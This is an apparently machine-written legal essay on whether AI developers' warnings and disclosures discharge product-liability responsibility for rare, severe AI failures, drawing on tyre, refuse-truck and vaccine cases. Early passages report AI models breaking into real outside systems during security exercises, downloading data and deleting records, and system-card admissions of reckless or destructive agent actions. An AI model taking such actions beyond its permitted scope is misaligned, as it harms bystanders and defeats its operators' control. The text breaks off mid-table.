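# Can warnings and disclosures discharge responsibility for rare, severe AI failures?

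## What can a warning do for the maker of a dangerous product?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish statements that those systems may sometimes do serious harm. These statements have a limited effect under product liability law, which decides when a maker must pay for injuries its product causes. A warning that lets people avoid a danger can reduce, and sometimes eliminate, the maker's liability for that danger. But most American courts also expect a maker to design out a danger if it can do so at reasonable cost, even if it gave a warning. Judges developed these rules in cases about machines, tyres, household goods and medicines, and the first AI lawsuits are now testing them.

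Here, a disclosure is any statement of risk by a developer, to anyone. A warning is a disclosure meant to let the recipient avoid the danger or decline the product. A disclaimer is a statement meant to limit what the maker promises or what people can sue it for. To discharge a duty is to satisfy it so fully that no liability or blame remains for the harm.

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Once in several million tasks, the agent damages a stranger's computer system. The developer knew this could happen and said so in a document it published on the day of release. A small accounting firm that had never bought or used the agent, or seen the document, loses its records in one of these failures.

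Something close to this has already happened in testing. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, described four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of model runs and found those four incidents and no others as serious. These figures don't give a failure rate for customers, because a misconfiguration had left the exercises connected to the internet and the models ran without the cyber safeguards that ship with released versions. Anthropic had disclosed this kind of failure in earlier system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's tests and limits, but only in milder forms.

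### Negligence, strict liability and defects

The accounting firm could sue the developer for negligence, but it would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. In the nineteenth century, such a claim usually also required a contract between the injured person and the maker, which a bystander does not have. The New York judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected that requirement in MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co. (1916), where a wheel had crumbled on a car that the owner bought from a dealer. The law firm Hanson Bridgett quotes Cardozo as reasoning that if the maker is negligent, "where danger is to be foreseen, liability will lie."

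The firm could also rely on strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. The classic American statement is section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, issued in 1965. A Restatement summarizes judge-made law and has no force until courts adopt it, but the great majority of states adopted section 402A. Silverglate explains in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts* that the section's main effect was to let injured people sue a manufacturer with whom they had no contract. Under section 402A, a seller can be liable even after taking "all possible care", but the section itself covers only users and consumers. The Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, completed in 1997, covers harm to "persons or property" without that limit, so its wording covers the accounting firm.

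The Third Restatement divides defects into three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a bad weld on one car out of thousands.
- A design defect is a foreseeable danger in the product's plan that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced, where the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative.
- A warning defect is a foreseeable danger that reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced, where the product is not reasonably safe without them.

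An AI model's rare failures fit badly into the manufacturing category. Customers run copies of the same model, so the tendency to go wrong once in several million tasks is present in every copy. Twerski and Henderson (2015), in *Fixing Failure to Warn*, call dangers of this sort generic. The two law professors were the Third Restatement's reporters, meaning its drafters, and they add that "strict" is a misleading word for generic defects. Many courts use it, but they decide whether a defect exists by an analysis that is essentially about fault. So the accounting firm would probably have to show something that the developer should have done differently, in the design or in the warning. (It would also have to persuade the court that an AI model is a product at all, a point in dispute in the AI lawsuits.)

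Ausness, in *Danger Is My Business*, points out that makers may lawfully sell many unsafe products, because liability depends on a defect. On the prevailing view, a maker must add a precaution only if it costs less than the accidents it would prevent. Geistfeld (1997), in *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, gives the example of a product with a one in a hundred chance of causing $1,000 of damage. The average cost of the risk is $10, so a safety feature that removes it for $5 is worth having. The same calculation applies to rare, severe AI failures, because the amount a developer must spend depends on both the likelihood and the size of the harm. If an agent does $10 million of damage once in five million tasks, the average loss is $2 a task. A check that prevented the damage for 50 cents a task would be worth having, unless it made the agent much less useful.

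Publishing a risk can even weaken the developer's defense against a design claim. These claims concern foreseeable dangers, so a maker can often defend itself by arguing that nobody could have expected a rare accident. That argument is hard to make if the maker predicted the accident in print.

### Comment j and comment l

The American Law Institute attaches explanatory comments to its rules, and two of these comments contradict each other on warnings. Under comment j to section 402A, a seller who has given a warning "may reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded", and a product that is safe for those who follow the warning is not defective. Read literally, comment j would let the developer of the AI agent defeat a design claim by writing "have a person approve every action on an outside system", even if few customers had the staff to do it.

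Comment l to section 2 of the Third Restatement requires a maker to design out a risk if it reasonably can and a warning would leave "a significant residuum" of that risk. Warnings may not reach users, and users may be inattentive or lack the motivation to obey them. The comment ends: "Warnings are not, however, a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design." The reporters described comment j as "unfortunate language".

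Comment l also offers makers some protection, since adequate warnings will normally be sufficient where no alternative design can reasonably avoid the risk. A developer who could show that nobody knows how to train the failure out of the agent, or to contain it at tolerable cost, would rely on that provision, much like the makers of drugs that the law calls unavoidably unsafe. Much therefore depends on the technical question of what else the developer could have done.

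Design is preferred to warnings because a warning prevents harm only if somebody changes their behaviour. In this it resembles a seat belt, which protects only a passenger who buckles it. Twerski and Henderson compare the belt with an airbag, which protects a passenger who does nothing. Moore and Lewis (2021), in *Remove Child Before Washing*, describe the same preference in safety engineering, where engineers design the hazard out, guard against it if designing it out would ruin the product, and warn only about what is left.

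An accident on a refuse truck shows why courts adopted this view. In 1970, Leslie Uloth, a labourer for the town of Amesbury, Massachusetts, was collecting rubbish on a truck with a rear step for workers. The compacting blade closed like scissors against a sill a foot above the step. Uloth started the blade, lit a cigarette, heard the engine grow louder and assumed the truck was about to leave. He jumped onto the step and lost his balance, and the blade severed his foot. The jury found that the makers of the truck body had been negligent in their design but not in their warnings. The makers appealed, seeking a rule that a design cannot be negligent if the warnings are adequate or the danger is obvious.

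In *Uloth v. City Tank Corp* (1978), Justice Abrams refused to let a manufacturer "discharge its total responsibility to workers by simply warning of the dangers". A worker may have to choose between a dangerous machine and no job, and a warning cannot prevent injuries that come from instinct, forgetfulness or a moment's inattention. Abrams treated the warning as one factor for the jury, and held that a jury should hear the case whenever the plaintiff can show an available design change that would reduce the risk without undue cost or loss of performance. The Third Restatement uses nearly the same accident to illustrate comment l, and a federal appeals court still cited *Uloth* as authority in 2026.

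Uloth slipped, but it is harder to sympathise with Roberto Martinez, who saw a clear warning and went ahead in the case that became the Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). He was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim. The tyre had a label prohibiting this, with an explanation that the tyre would burst and a picture of a worker thrown into the air. The label also prohibited leaning over the tyre during inflation. Martinez leaned over it and it exploded. He had assumed that the sizes matched because he had taken a 16-inch tyre off the same rim.

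The Martinez family based their case on the bead, the bundle of steel wire that holds a tyre to its rim, and did not criticise the label. Goodrich used a bead that could break at 60 pounds per square inch if the tyre and rim were mismatched. An alternative, wound from a single strand, would hold to at least 130. One competitor had used such a bead in light truck tyres since 1977, and Goodrich adopted it for some of its own in 1991, a year after it made the tyre that injured Martinez. Minutes of trade meetings in 1972 and a company test in 1976 showed that the industry, and then Goodrich, had long known about the explosions. Goodrich's own engineer agreed at trial that design matters more than warnings, because people who encounter a product may miss its warning. The court upheld the jury's finding of a defect by five votes to four. It refused to follow comment j and treated the warning as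 one factor for the jury to weigh.

The four dissenters made a serious argument that applies directly to rare failures. Justice Nathan Hecht agreed that comment j was wrong, but thought the majority had ignored the words "significant residuum". The record contained only one other claimed injury involving a tyre with the warning label, although manufacturers had made thousands of such tyres and more than thirty million of the larger wheels. Following the label would have prevented the injury altogether, while the stronger bead would only have made an explosion less likely. Hecht compared the tyre to an aerosol can, which nobody calls defective just because it can explode in a fire. On this view, when a danger is rare and a warning gives people an easy way to avoid it, a judge should rule for the maker without sending the case to a jury. The majority accepted that the low number of accidents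 was relevant and might persuade many juries, but would not treat it as conclusive.

Even Hecht's reasoning would give limited help to the developer of the AI agent, because it depends on the warned person being able to avoid the danger easily, as Martinez could have done by standing back from the tyre. A customer of the agent may be unable to tell which of several million tasks will go wrong, and the accounting firm had no chance to do anything. An appeal in the District of Columbia, described in FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability*, is closer to the firm's position. A worker had reversed a milling machine over a colleague. The manual told operators to check the reversing alarm and look for other people, and a sign on the machine told everyone to keep ten feet away. The court still upheld an award of $16.7 million.

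Some courts still apply comment j. In Hickerson v. Yamaha Motor Corporation, a case about a jet ski, a federal appeals court applying South Carolina law held that an adequate warning defeated the design claim. South Carolina's legislature had written the comments to section 402A into its product liability statute in 1974. Moore and Lewis criticise the decision because it passed over a later ruling by the state's supreme court that adopted the Third Restatement's design test. Still, a developer could be liable in one state and not in another for the same accident with the same warning.

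### What makes a warning adequate

A warning helps the maker only if it is adequate. Goodrich's label is a fair model. It explained the mistake, the consequence and how to avoid both. It was prominent, with red and yellow highlights and a picture, and it reached the right person because it was attached to the tire Martinez was handling. FindLaw's *Legally Adequate Warning Labels* says that objective criteria for adequacy are lacking, that the question usually goes to the jury, and that jurors often conclude from the injury itself that the warning must have been inadequate. According to In Compliance's *The Duty to Warn*, the common law also has no rule for when a risk is too small to mention.

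This difficulty is acute when the danger is rare. Twerski and Henderson discuss Moran v. Fabergé, in which a teenager poured cologne onto a lit candle to scent it and the flames burned her friend. The cologne had caused no accident in twenty-seven years, and its vapour caught fire only within a quarter of an inch of a flame. Maryland's highest court reinstated the jury's verdict against the manufacturer for failing to warn. But a large red notice on the bottle would have exaggerated the danger, and an accurate sentence in small type would probably have gone unread. If the manufacturer had added a notice for every other danger of the same size, customers might have ignored them all.

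The plaintiff must also show that a better warning would have made a difference. Geistfeld separates warnings about how to use a product from warnings about risks that remain even in proper use. "Do not light this grill indoors" is a warning about use, and a buyer who follows it can keep the grill and stay safe. "This agent may occasionally take destructive actions" is mostly a warning of the second kind. The customer can heed it mainly by not using the agent, or by not using it for some kinds of work. Geistfeld argues that plaintiffs could rarely produce good evidence that they would have given up a useful product over a remote risk, and that without some help from the courts, sellers would have too little reason to disclose such risks.

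Many courts help plaintiffs through what lawyers call the heeding presumption. They presume that the person would have followed an adequate warning, and the defendant may then try to prove otherwise. In Texas the presumption grew out of the first part of comment j, a sentence written to benefit sellers that now also helps plaintiffs. Jacobson (2022), in a paper for defence lawyers, objects that the presumption all but eliminates the plaintiff's burden of proving causation. Courts in Montana and Nevada have rejected it. Twerski and Henderson would keep a version of it but require plaintiffs to specify the warning they wanted, so that a court can compare it with the one they got. That seems reasonable in the case of the AI agent, where a claim that the developer should have said more is easy to make but hard to test. The accounting firm would also have to show that a better warning would have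 changed what the developer's customer did, since the firm itself had no decision to make.

### Assumption of risk and contractual disclaimers

A warning can also be evidence that the injured person assumed the risk, a defence that applies when somebody knew of a danger, understood it and chose to face it. Courts judge whether a maker's warning was adequate by what reasonable users need, but this defence depends on the state of mind of the particular person who was injured. In Uloth's case, Abrams considered his learning disability, his eighth-grade education and his lack of instruction on the machine, and declined to hold that he had accepted the risk. A published warning does not prove that a given user read it or understood the danger. The defence fails against the accounting firm because the firm did not know that the agent existed.

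With a contractual disclaimer, the customer clicks to accept terms under which the developer promises little and caps what it will pay. Such terms can be effective between the two of them, particularly when both are businesses and the loss is financial, but they cannot take away the rights of someone who never agreed to them. Even a buyer's agreement has limited force in product liability, since under section 18 of the Third Restatement a disclaimer does not bar a claim for personal injury from a defective new product. A contract can still determine who bears the cost in the end. If the customer has promised to reimburse the developer for claims by outsiders, those outsiders can still sue the developer, but the customer owes the developer for the cost of their claims.

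### How AI developers disclose risk, and to whom

AI developers spread their disclosures over several kinds of document with different readers. The most visible is the on-screen notice, typically a one-line warning near the text box that the system can make mistakes. It reaches the person typing, but when an agent runs in the background or inside another company's software, there may be nobody at the screen. Terms of use go to whoever opens the account, often a company's purchasing or legal department, and the employee who later runs the agent may never see them.

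System cards are public, but readers have to look for them, and they are technical documents best suited to researchers, journalists and larger business customers. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model "does sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions" in pursuit of a user's goals. That sentence identifies the hazard but, unlike Goodrich's label, gives customers no way to recognise or avoid the dangerous task.

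Risk reports deal with larger dangers and have an even more specialised readership. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) begins its account of autonomous AI with the threat of sabotage by the company's own models. The company once rated the overall risk from misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that departs from what the developer intended, as "very low". It had raised the rating to "low" by a later release, as the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* notes. A regulator or an outside evaluator can use a change like that, but it would not help a customer decide what to let the agent do day to day.

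Some of the starkest language appears in securities filings, which are written for investors. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, risk factors took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The dangers include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and AI systems that could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention." American companies must list such risks before they sell shares so that buyers can judge what might happen to their money. The filing lists safety incidents, regulatory intervention, damage to Anthropic's reputation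 and harm to its business as the consequences if safety measures fall behind the models.

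## What protection do drug makers get by warning?

Warnings protect makers of prescription drugs more than makers of tyres or refuse trucks. If a company prepares a drug properly and warns doctors of its dangers, a patient harmed by one of those dangers will usually have no claim against the company, even if nobody warned the patient. This protection depends on how drugs reach patients, and courts have withdrawn it from makers whose products reached patients in some other way. That condition matters for AI developers, who might hope for the same protection because they also sell useful products with rare, severe failures that they do not know how to remove.

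### Comment k and unavoidably unsafe products

When the American Law Institute debated section 402A in 1961, some members wanted to exempt prescription drugs from strict liability. As Henderson and Twerski recount in *Drug Design Liability* (2015), the members voted down both an exemption in the rule and a comment excluding drugs. William Prosser, the section's drafter, then wrote comment k, which keeps drugs within the section but treats them more leniently.

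Comment k covers "unavoidably unsafe products", which nobody can make safe for ordinary use "in the present state of human knowledge". Prosser's main example was the Pasteur vaccine for rabies. It often did serious damage, but rabies was invariably fatal, so doctors were right to use it. Under the comment, such a product is not defective if it is "properly prepared, and accompanied by proper directions and warning". A maker who doesn't warn of a known danger therefore loses this protection.

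Henderson and Twerski call comment k an "ill-conceived jumble of ideas". They think Prosser failed to distinguish two kinds of danger. Some dangers are inherent in what a product does. For example, removing a car's engine would make the car much safer but impossible to drive. Other dangers remain only because nobody has yet learned how to remove them. The AI agent's rare failures are mostly of the second kind, since deleting a stranger's records contributes nothing to the agent's usefulness.

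The second half of the comment covers new and experimental drugs, for which there has been too little medical experience to give any assurance of safety. A newly released AI model seems more like these drugs than like the rabies vaccine. However, Henderson and Twerski point out that federal law requires informed consent from people who take investigational drugs, and they think Prosser should have left this half out.

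Courts have read comment k in different ways. During the 1980s and 1990s, many took it to rule out design claims against makers of prescription drugs, so patients could sue only over a manufacturing error or an inadequate warning. Other courts required the maker to prove that the particular drug was unavoidably unsafe. Henderson and Twerski object that this forces the maker to prove a negative, that no safer design existed. They also doubt that a safer drug counts as an alternative design, because it is usually a different molecule.

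### The design test in section 6

Section 6 of the Third Restatement replaces comment k with separate rules for drugs and medical devices. Under section 6(c), a drug's design is defective only if reasonable health-care providers who knew its risks and benefits would not prescribe it "for any class of patients". This test is much easier for makers to meet than the one for ordinary products. *Drug Designs Are Different* (Henderson and Twerski, 2001) discusses a breast implant that is riskier than a rival but softer and more natural. The design passes because some patients have good reason to prefer it. A court can find a car defective if it is too dangerous for most drivers, even if experts can handle it, because nobody at the dealership makes sure that only experts buy it. With drugs, the doctor is supposed to make sure that only suitable patients get them.

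A plaintiff can still point to a safer alternative under section 6(c), but only one that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already approved and that doctors could already prescribe. The lawyer George Conk argued that this limit would excuse a company that could have developed a safer product but did not. His example was blood products that infected haemophiliacs with hepatitis C before manufacturers introduced heat treatment. Henderson and Twerski reply that the blood cases would have had the same result under the ordinary design test. They also think that courts cannot sensibly decide whether the FDA would have approved a drug that no company had submitted. Their second point has some merit, but it applies only to products that need a regulator's permission, and an AI developer can usually change its model or safeguards without it.

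A recent decision shows how far the leniency can go. In the California Supreme Court's *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026), patients said that Gilead's HIV drug had injured them. They conceded that the drug was not defective, but alleged that Gilead had already invented an equally effective and less toxic one and had unreasonably delayed selling it. The court ruled for Gilead by six votes to one, according to the Daily Journal's *California Supreme Court shields drugmakers from liability over delayed safer drugs*. It held that makers owe users of a nondefective drug no duty of care over "whether and when to commercialize" a safer one, as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Holds That Drug Manufacturers Cannot Be Held Liable* (2026). By contrast, Goodrich lost the Martinez case largely because it had not used a stronger tyre bead that was available.

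### The doctor as learned intermediary

Under Section 6(d) of the Restatement, a drug maker must give reasonable warnings to doctors and other providers who are in a position to reduce the risk. It must warn the patient directly only if it knows, or has reason to know, that no provider will be in that position. This is the Restatement's version of the learned intermediary rule, which lets a maker discharge its duty to the patient by warning the doctor.

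Courts usually give three reasons for the rule. Doctors have the expertise to understand technical information about a drug. They know the patient's other illnesses and medicines, so they can weigh the drug's risks for that patient. They are also in contact with the patient, while the maker usually is not, because pharmacists tend to dispense prescription drugs from bulk containers with no leaflet from the maker. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), Judge John Minor Wisdom of the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit described the doctor's choice as an "individualized medical judgment bottomed on a knowledge of both patient and palliative".

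A maker that has warned the doctor adequately is not liable if the doctor fails to tell the patient. The patient may then have a claim against the doctor. The California Supreme Court's *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024) adds that the rule is neither an immunity nor a defence. It settles whom the maker must warn, and a maker that fails to warn the doctor is still in breach of its duty to the patient. So responsibility does move under this rule, but it moves to a professional who has accepted legal duties towards the person at risk. (Whether doctors act on the warnings they receive is a separate matter.)

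### Davis v. Wyeth and the one-in-a-million risk

The rule does not protect a drug maker when no doctor chooses the drug for the patient. In March 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy 39-year-old, took a dose of Wyeth's Type III Sabin oral polio vaccine, which contained live virus, at a mass clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. The town had no doctor, and a pharmacist ran the clinic. Within thirty days Davis showed symptoms of polio, which left him paralysed from the waist down.

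Six months earlier, the Surgeon General had announced that Type III vaccine appeared to cause polio in fewer than one case per million doses. The cases were concentrated among adults, so an advisory committee recommended giving the vaccine only to children in mass campaigns. A Wyeth salesman helping to organise the clinics read about the announcement in a newspaper and told the local medical society. Wyeth also put excerpts from the Surgeon General's report in an insert with each 100-dose bottle, but neither the pharmacist nor Davis read it. The posters at the clinics mentioned no risk, and a Wyeth fact sheet printed before the announcement described the vaccine as completely safe for all ages.

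In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), the Ninth Circuit accepted that the vaccine was unavoidably unsafe in the sense of comment k, and that a warning to the prescribing doctor is ordinarily enough. But nobody at the clinic had weighed the risk for Davis individually. The majority held that in such a situation the maker must see that warnings reach the people taking the drug, either by warning them itself or by obliging its customer to do so. Wyeth could have used posters, advertisements or a form for patients to read and sign. The court ordered a new trial, at which a jury would still have to decide whether the vaccine had caused Davis's polio. Judge Oliver Hamlin dissented because he thought Wyeth had done enough by informing the medical society that ran the programme.

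Wyeth also argued that a risk of less than one in a million was too small to mention. The majority rejected this "purely statistical point of view". It accepted that some risks are trifling compared with the benefit, but held that a court must consider the severity of the harm as well as its likelihood. A maker must warn if weighing the risk against the benefit calls for "a true choice judgment, medical or personal". The California Supreme Court still excuses makers from warning about risks "so remote and insignificant as to be negligible". By the reasoning in *Davis*, a remote risk of paralysis is not insignificant.

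To show that Davis had a real choice, the majority compared his risk from the vaccine with his risk from natural polio. The dose carried a risk of less than one per million, and the Surgeon General's office had predicted about 0.9 natural cases per million among people over 20 in 1962, so the two risks looked about equal. But the prediction covers a single season, while a vaccine can protect for many years. If the natural risk had stayed at that level, an adult who went unvaccinated for twenty years would have faced a total risk of about 18 per million. Polio was in decline, so 18 is probably much too high. But even if the natural rate had halved every year from 0.9, the total would have approached 1.8 per million, which is still more than the risk from the dose. On these figures, Wyeth was probably right that the vaccine was the safer choice for an average adult.

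Several other facts support the court's conclusion. The vaccine figure was an average over all ages, and the Surgeon General had said that the risk for adults was greater. Davis lived in an area with very little polio. He could have waited to see whether that changed, or asked about the older Salk vaccine, which used killed virus. Official advice was also mixed. By December 1962 the authorities were recommending vaccination especially for parents of young children, a group that included Davis, but only "with the full recognition of its very small risk". A sensible adult could have decided either way, which is all the court's test requires.

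AI failure rates need the same care over time periods. A rate of one in five million tasks sounds negligible to someone deciding whether to run one task. A company that runs 100,000 tasks a year at that rate has about a 2% chance of a failure each year, and may well think that risk requires a decision.

### Reyes v. Wyeth and the warning that stopped at the nurse

In *Reyes*, unlike in *Davis*, the person giving the vaccine had read the warning. In May 1970 a nurse at a county clinic in Mission, Texas, gave Wyeth's oral polio vaccine to Anita Reyes, who was eight months old. About two weeks later Anita fell ill with polio, which paralysed her from the waist down. The nurse, Lenore Wiley, testified that she had read the insert but that nurses at the clinic did not pass its warnings on to parents. Anita's mother, whose main language was Spanish, had signed a form that released the State of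 Texas from liability but did not mention any danger.

A jury awarded the family $200,000. Wyeth appealed, arguing that it had warned the state health department, had taken no active part in the clinic and did not know that the clinic would give out the vaccine without a doctor's judgment. The Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict. It treated Wyeth as an expert on its trade, including how vaccines reached the public. Wyeth's own witness had testified that companies commonly knew most people got the Sabin vaccine at mass sessions or county clinics. The court also rejected the argument that the mother had assumed the risk, because she had not known about it.

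The opinion also explains why a warning was worth giving even though nobody could tell which children the vaccine would harm. Texas courts had excused makers from warning about very unusual allergies because people who do not know they have the allergy will ignore the warning. Vaccine-induced polio was different because the risk seemed to be spread evenly over everyone without natural immunity, so each parent could understand that their own child was in the group at risk. A similar argument would apply to an AI failure that could happen in any customer's work.

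Causation was the weakest part of the family's case. Wyeth's experts thought that Anita had probably caught a natural strain during a local epidemic, but the jury did not accept this. A warning might also have made no difference, since the mother returned to the clinic for two more doses after Anita fell ill, still unaware of the danger. The court relied on the heeding presumption and assumed that the parents would have acted on a warning. Some local paediatricians had by then begun giving babies killed-virus vaccine before the live one, so warned parents would have had at least one alternative. Judge Wisdom wrote that a warning would "perhaps" have prevented Anita's polio but "unquestionably would have avoided Wyeth's liability," which means it was much more certain to protect the maker than the child.

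Vaccine makers responded by changing their contracts. Merck hesitated to sell its measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC). It agreed after the CDC promised either to ensure that a doctor made an individual judgment for each patient or to give patients meaningful warnings in language they could understand. The vaccine had been associated with a fatal brain disease in about one case per million doses. Lisa Mazur, a Philadelphia schoolgirl, developed the disease after a vaccination session in her school gymnasium. Her mother said that the CDC's information sheet never reached her.

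In *Mazur v. Merck & Co*, the Third Circuit decided that the school nurse was not a learned intermediary. She could not prescribe drugs, did not know that the vaccine might cause this disease, and mainly checked the children's forms and looked for signs of illness. Merck still won, because Pennsylvania law required it to take only reasonable care to inform people, and its contract with the CDC was enough. A maker can therefore discharge its duty through an organisation that promises to warn, even if the warning may not have arrived. Such cases are now less common because Congress has set up a compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

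### Advertising to patients

The learned intermediary rule is based on the assumption that drug makers inform doctors, who then inform patients. Wyeth departed from that pattern with Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implanted in the upper arm. According to the women who sued, Wyeth began advertising it in 1991 on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* and *Cosmopolitan*, praising its convenience without mentioning that removal could cause pain and scarring. Two lower courts dismissed their claims because Wyeth owed its warnings to doctors.

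The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc* (1999) reversed those rulings. The majority reasoned that the drug industry had spent $1.3 billion on consumer advertising in 1998 and could hardly claim it had no way to reach patients. A maker whose advertisements encouraged patients to ask for a drug by name also could not object that direct warnings would interfere between doctor and patient. The court cited an FDA survey in which only a third of 1,000 patients had heard from their doctors about dangerous side effects. It held that a maker who advertises a drug to consumers may owe them a warning too, although New Jersey law presumes that an FDA-approved warning is adequate. AI developers also sell directly to the public and can put a message on the user's screen, so they would find it hard to argue that they cannot reach users.

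Few courts followed *Perez*. The Fifth Circuit, applying Texas law, kept the learned intermediary rule for Norplant, the drug at issue in *Perez*. The Federalist Society's *West Virginia Supreme Court Strikes Down Learned Intermediary Rule* reports that no other jurisdiction adopted the New Jersey court's reasoning until 2007, when West Virginia's highest court went much further.

*State Ex Rel. Johnson & Johnson Corp. v. Karl* concerned Nancy Gellner, who died suddenly on her third day of taking Propulsid, a drug her doctor had prescribed. Johnson & Johnson argued that it had only needed to warn the doctor. The majority of the West Virginia Supreme Court refused to adopt this learned intermediary rule at all. It traced the rule's origins to a 1925 case and its first application to a 1948 New York decision, long before drug companies advertised to patients, and found the usual reasons for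 it "largely outdated and unpersuasive". The court also disputed the common claim that nearly every state followed the rule, finding only 22 that did when it counted just statutes and decisions of the highest state courts. The Federalist Society article objects that the Gellner case didn't involve consumer advertising. That is a fair criticism of a decision that relied so heavily on advertising, and a narrower exception like New Jersey's would have met the court's concern.

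The decision lasted nine years, until the state's legislature restored the rule in February 2016. WLF's *West Virginia Legislatively Recognizes the Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2016) counts West Virginia as the 38th state to adopt it. Under *West Virginia Code §55-7-30*, a patient must prove that the maker unreasonably failed to warn providers who were in a position to reduce the risk. Unlike section 6(d), the statute has no separate provision for warning patients when no provider can reduce the risk. It leaves the courts to develop the rule, so a West Virginia court might still have to decide how the rule applies at a mass clinic.

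### What a patient must prove after a bad warning

The *Himes* decision concerns makers that failed to warn the doctor properly. Michelle Himes had severe depression that at least nine drugs had not helped. Her doctor gave her electroconvulsive therapy 26 times, using a machine made by Somatics. She said she had heard only about short-term memory loss and that she had suffered permanent brain damage and amnesia. Somatics argued that a better warning would have changed nothing, because the doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment anyway.

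The California Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument, because the patient makes the final decision about treatment. Otherwise, a maker could have defeated many claims with the testimony of one loyal or confident doctor. A patient can prove causation by showing that the doctor would have told her about the stronger warning and that an objectively prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment. But if the doctor would still have recommended it, she must show that a prudent person would have declined despite that advice. A jury may consider how ill she was and what other treatments remained. The burden of proof stays with the patient, whereas in *Reyes* the court presumed that the parents would have heeded a warning.

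The court also rejected Himes's claim that Somatics had to warn her directly once it had failed to warn her doctor. The court was concerned that patients who received technical warnings without a doctor's help might refuse treatment they needed.

### How far FDA approval protects a maker

The FDA must approve a new drug's label before the drug goes on sale, so a maker might expect approval to settle whether its warnings were adequate. Most claims for failure to warn arise under state law, so the legal question is whether federal law overrides, or pre-empts, that state law. It does so when a company cannot comply with both.

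In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a failure-to-warn claim over the danger of injecting Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug, directly into a vein. Wyeth argued that it could not have changed the approved label without breaking federal law. But an FDA regulation allowed a drug maker to strengthen a warning on its own initiative, and there was no evidence that the agency would have rejected the change. The Court described it as a central premise of federal drug law that "the manufacturer bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times."

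Federal law, however, requires makers of generic drugs to use the same label as the brand-name drug. In PLIVA v. Mensing (2011), two patients had developed tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movement, after taking generic metoclopramide for several years. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Generic Pharmaceutical Pre-emption Case* (2011) reports that the Court held that federal law pre-empted their claims for failure to warn, because the makers could not lawfully have strengthened the warning themselves.

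Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett (2013) extended this to design claims that turn on the adequacy of a warning. The drug was sulindac, a molecule too simple to redesign. Justia's *Mut. Pharma. Co. v. Bartlett* (2013) explains that the maker could have improved the drug's balance of risk and benefit only by strengthening its warnings, which federal law forbade. Oddly, two patients could therefore take the same compound with the same label and suffer the same injury, but only the one who took the brand-name version could sue the maker of their pills for an inadequate warning.

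The outcomes of these cases depended on whether the drug maker controlled its label, a test that gives little help to AI developers. A developer writes its own system cards and can revise them whenever it learns something new, so it is closer to Wyeth in the *Levine* case than to the generic makers.

### The conditions behind the protection

No court has listed all the conditions for this protection, and some cases were decided on only one or two of them. Together, though, the rules rest on five assumptions about how a drug reaches the patient.

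- Premarket testing. Researchers around the world tested the Sabin vaccine on between 700,000 and a million people before its American licence. That was a very large trial, but at a rate below one in a million it would have produced, on average, less than one case of vaccine-induced polio.
- A regulator-approved label. Somebody other than the maker has examined the evidence and the wording of the warning. Approval does not guarantee that a warning is adequate, but it makes it harder for the maker to play down a danger that the tests have revealed.
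- A duty to update. The Ninth Circuit did not blame Wyeth for saying nothing when the vaccine first went on sale, because nobody then knew of the risk. The duty to warn began when the evidence emerged. Makers do not always update willingly. Henderson and Twerski describe how Sandoz resisted FDA requests for warnings about strokes on Parlodel, a drug for stopping lactation, because it feared losing sales.
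- A gatekeeper. A patient cannot lawfully obtain a prescription drug unless a trained professional agrees to it. The doctor can refuse, choose another drug or watch for early signs of harm, so the warning reaches somebody who can act on it.
- A user who receives the benefit. The person who risked injury from the rabies vaccine was also the person whom it might save from rabies. Comment k and the *Davis* test both compare the danger of a product with its benefit, and when the same person bears one and receives the other, that person or their doctor can make the comparison.

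The accounting firm whose records the AI agent destroyed is outside this arrangement. It received no benefit from the agent, and no doctor or other adviser weighed the risk on its behalf. The drug cases therefore offer little support for the view that the developer can discharge its responsibility to the firm by warning its own customer.

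## Do ordinary users act on warnings about rare dangers?

Drug makers can rely on a doctor to read their warnings. Most people who use an AI system have nobody to do that for them, so a warning protects them only if they notice it, read it, understand it, believe it, remember it at the right moment and act on it. Glynn Davis, for example, never read the insert that came with his polio vaccine, and Roberto Martinez saw the warning label on his tyre but leaned over it anyway.

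The losses build up from step to step. If four out of five people get past each step, only about a quarter get past all six (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). These figures are only an illustration, but they show how most people can notice a warning while few obey it.

### From noticing to acting

*The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (Purmehdi and colleagues, 2017) combined 243 results from 66 articles. It separated labels that urge people to cut down or stop using a product from labels that explain how to use it safely. The table gives the average correlation between labels and each step, where 0 would mean the labels made no difference.

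| Step | Labels urging people to cut down or stop | Labels about safe use |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.32 | 0.35 |
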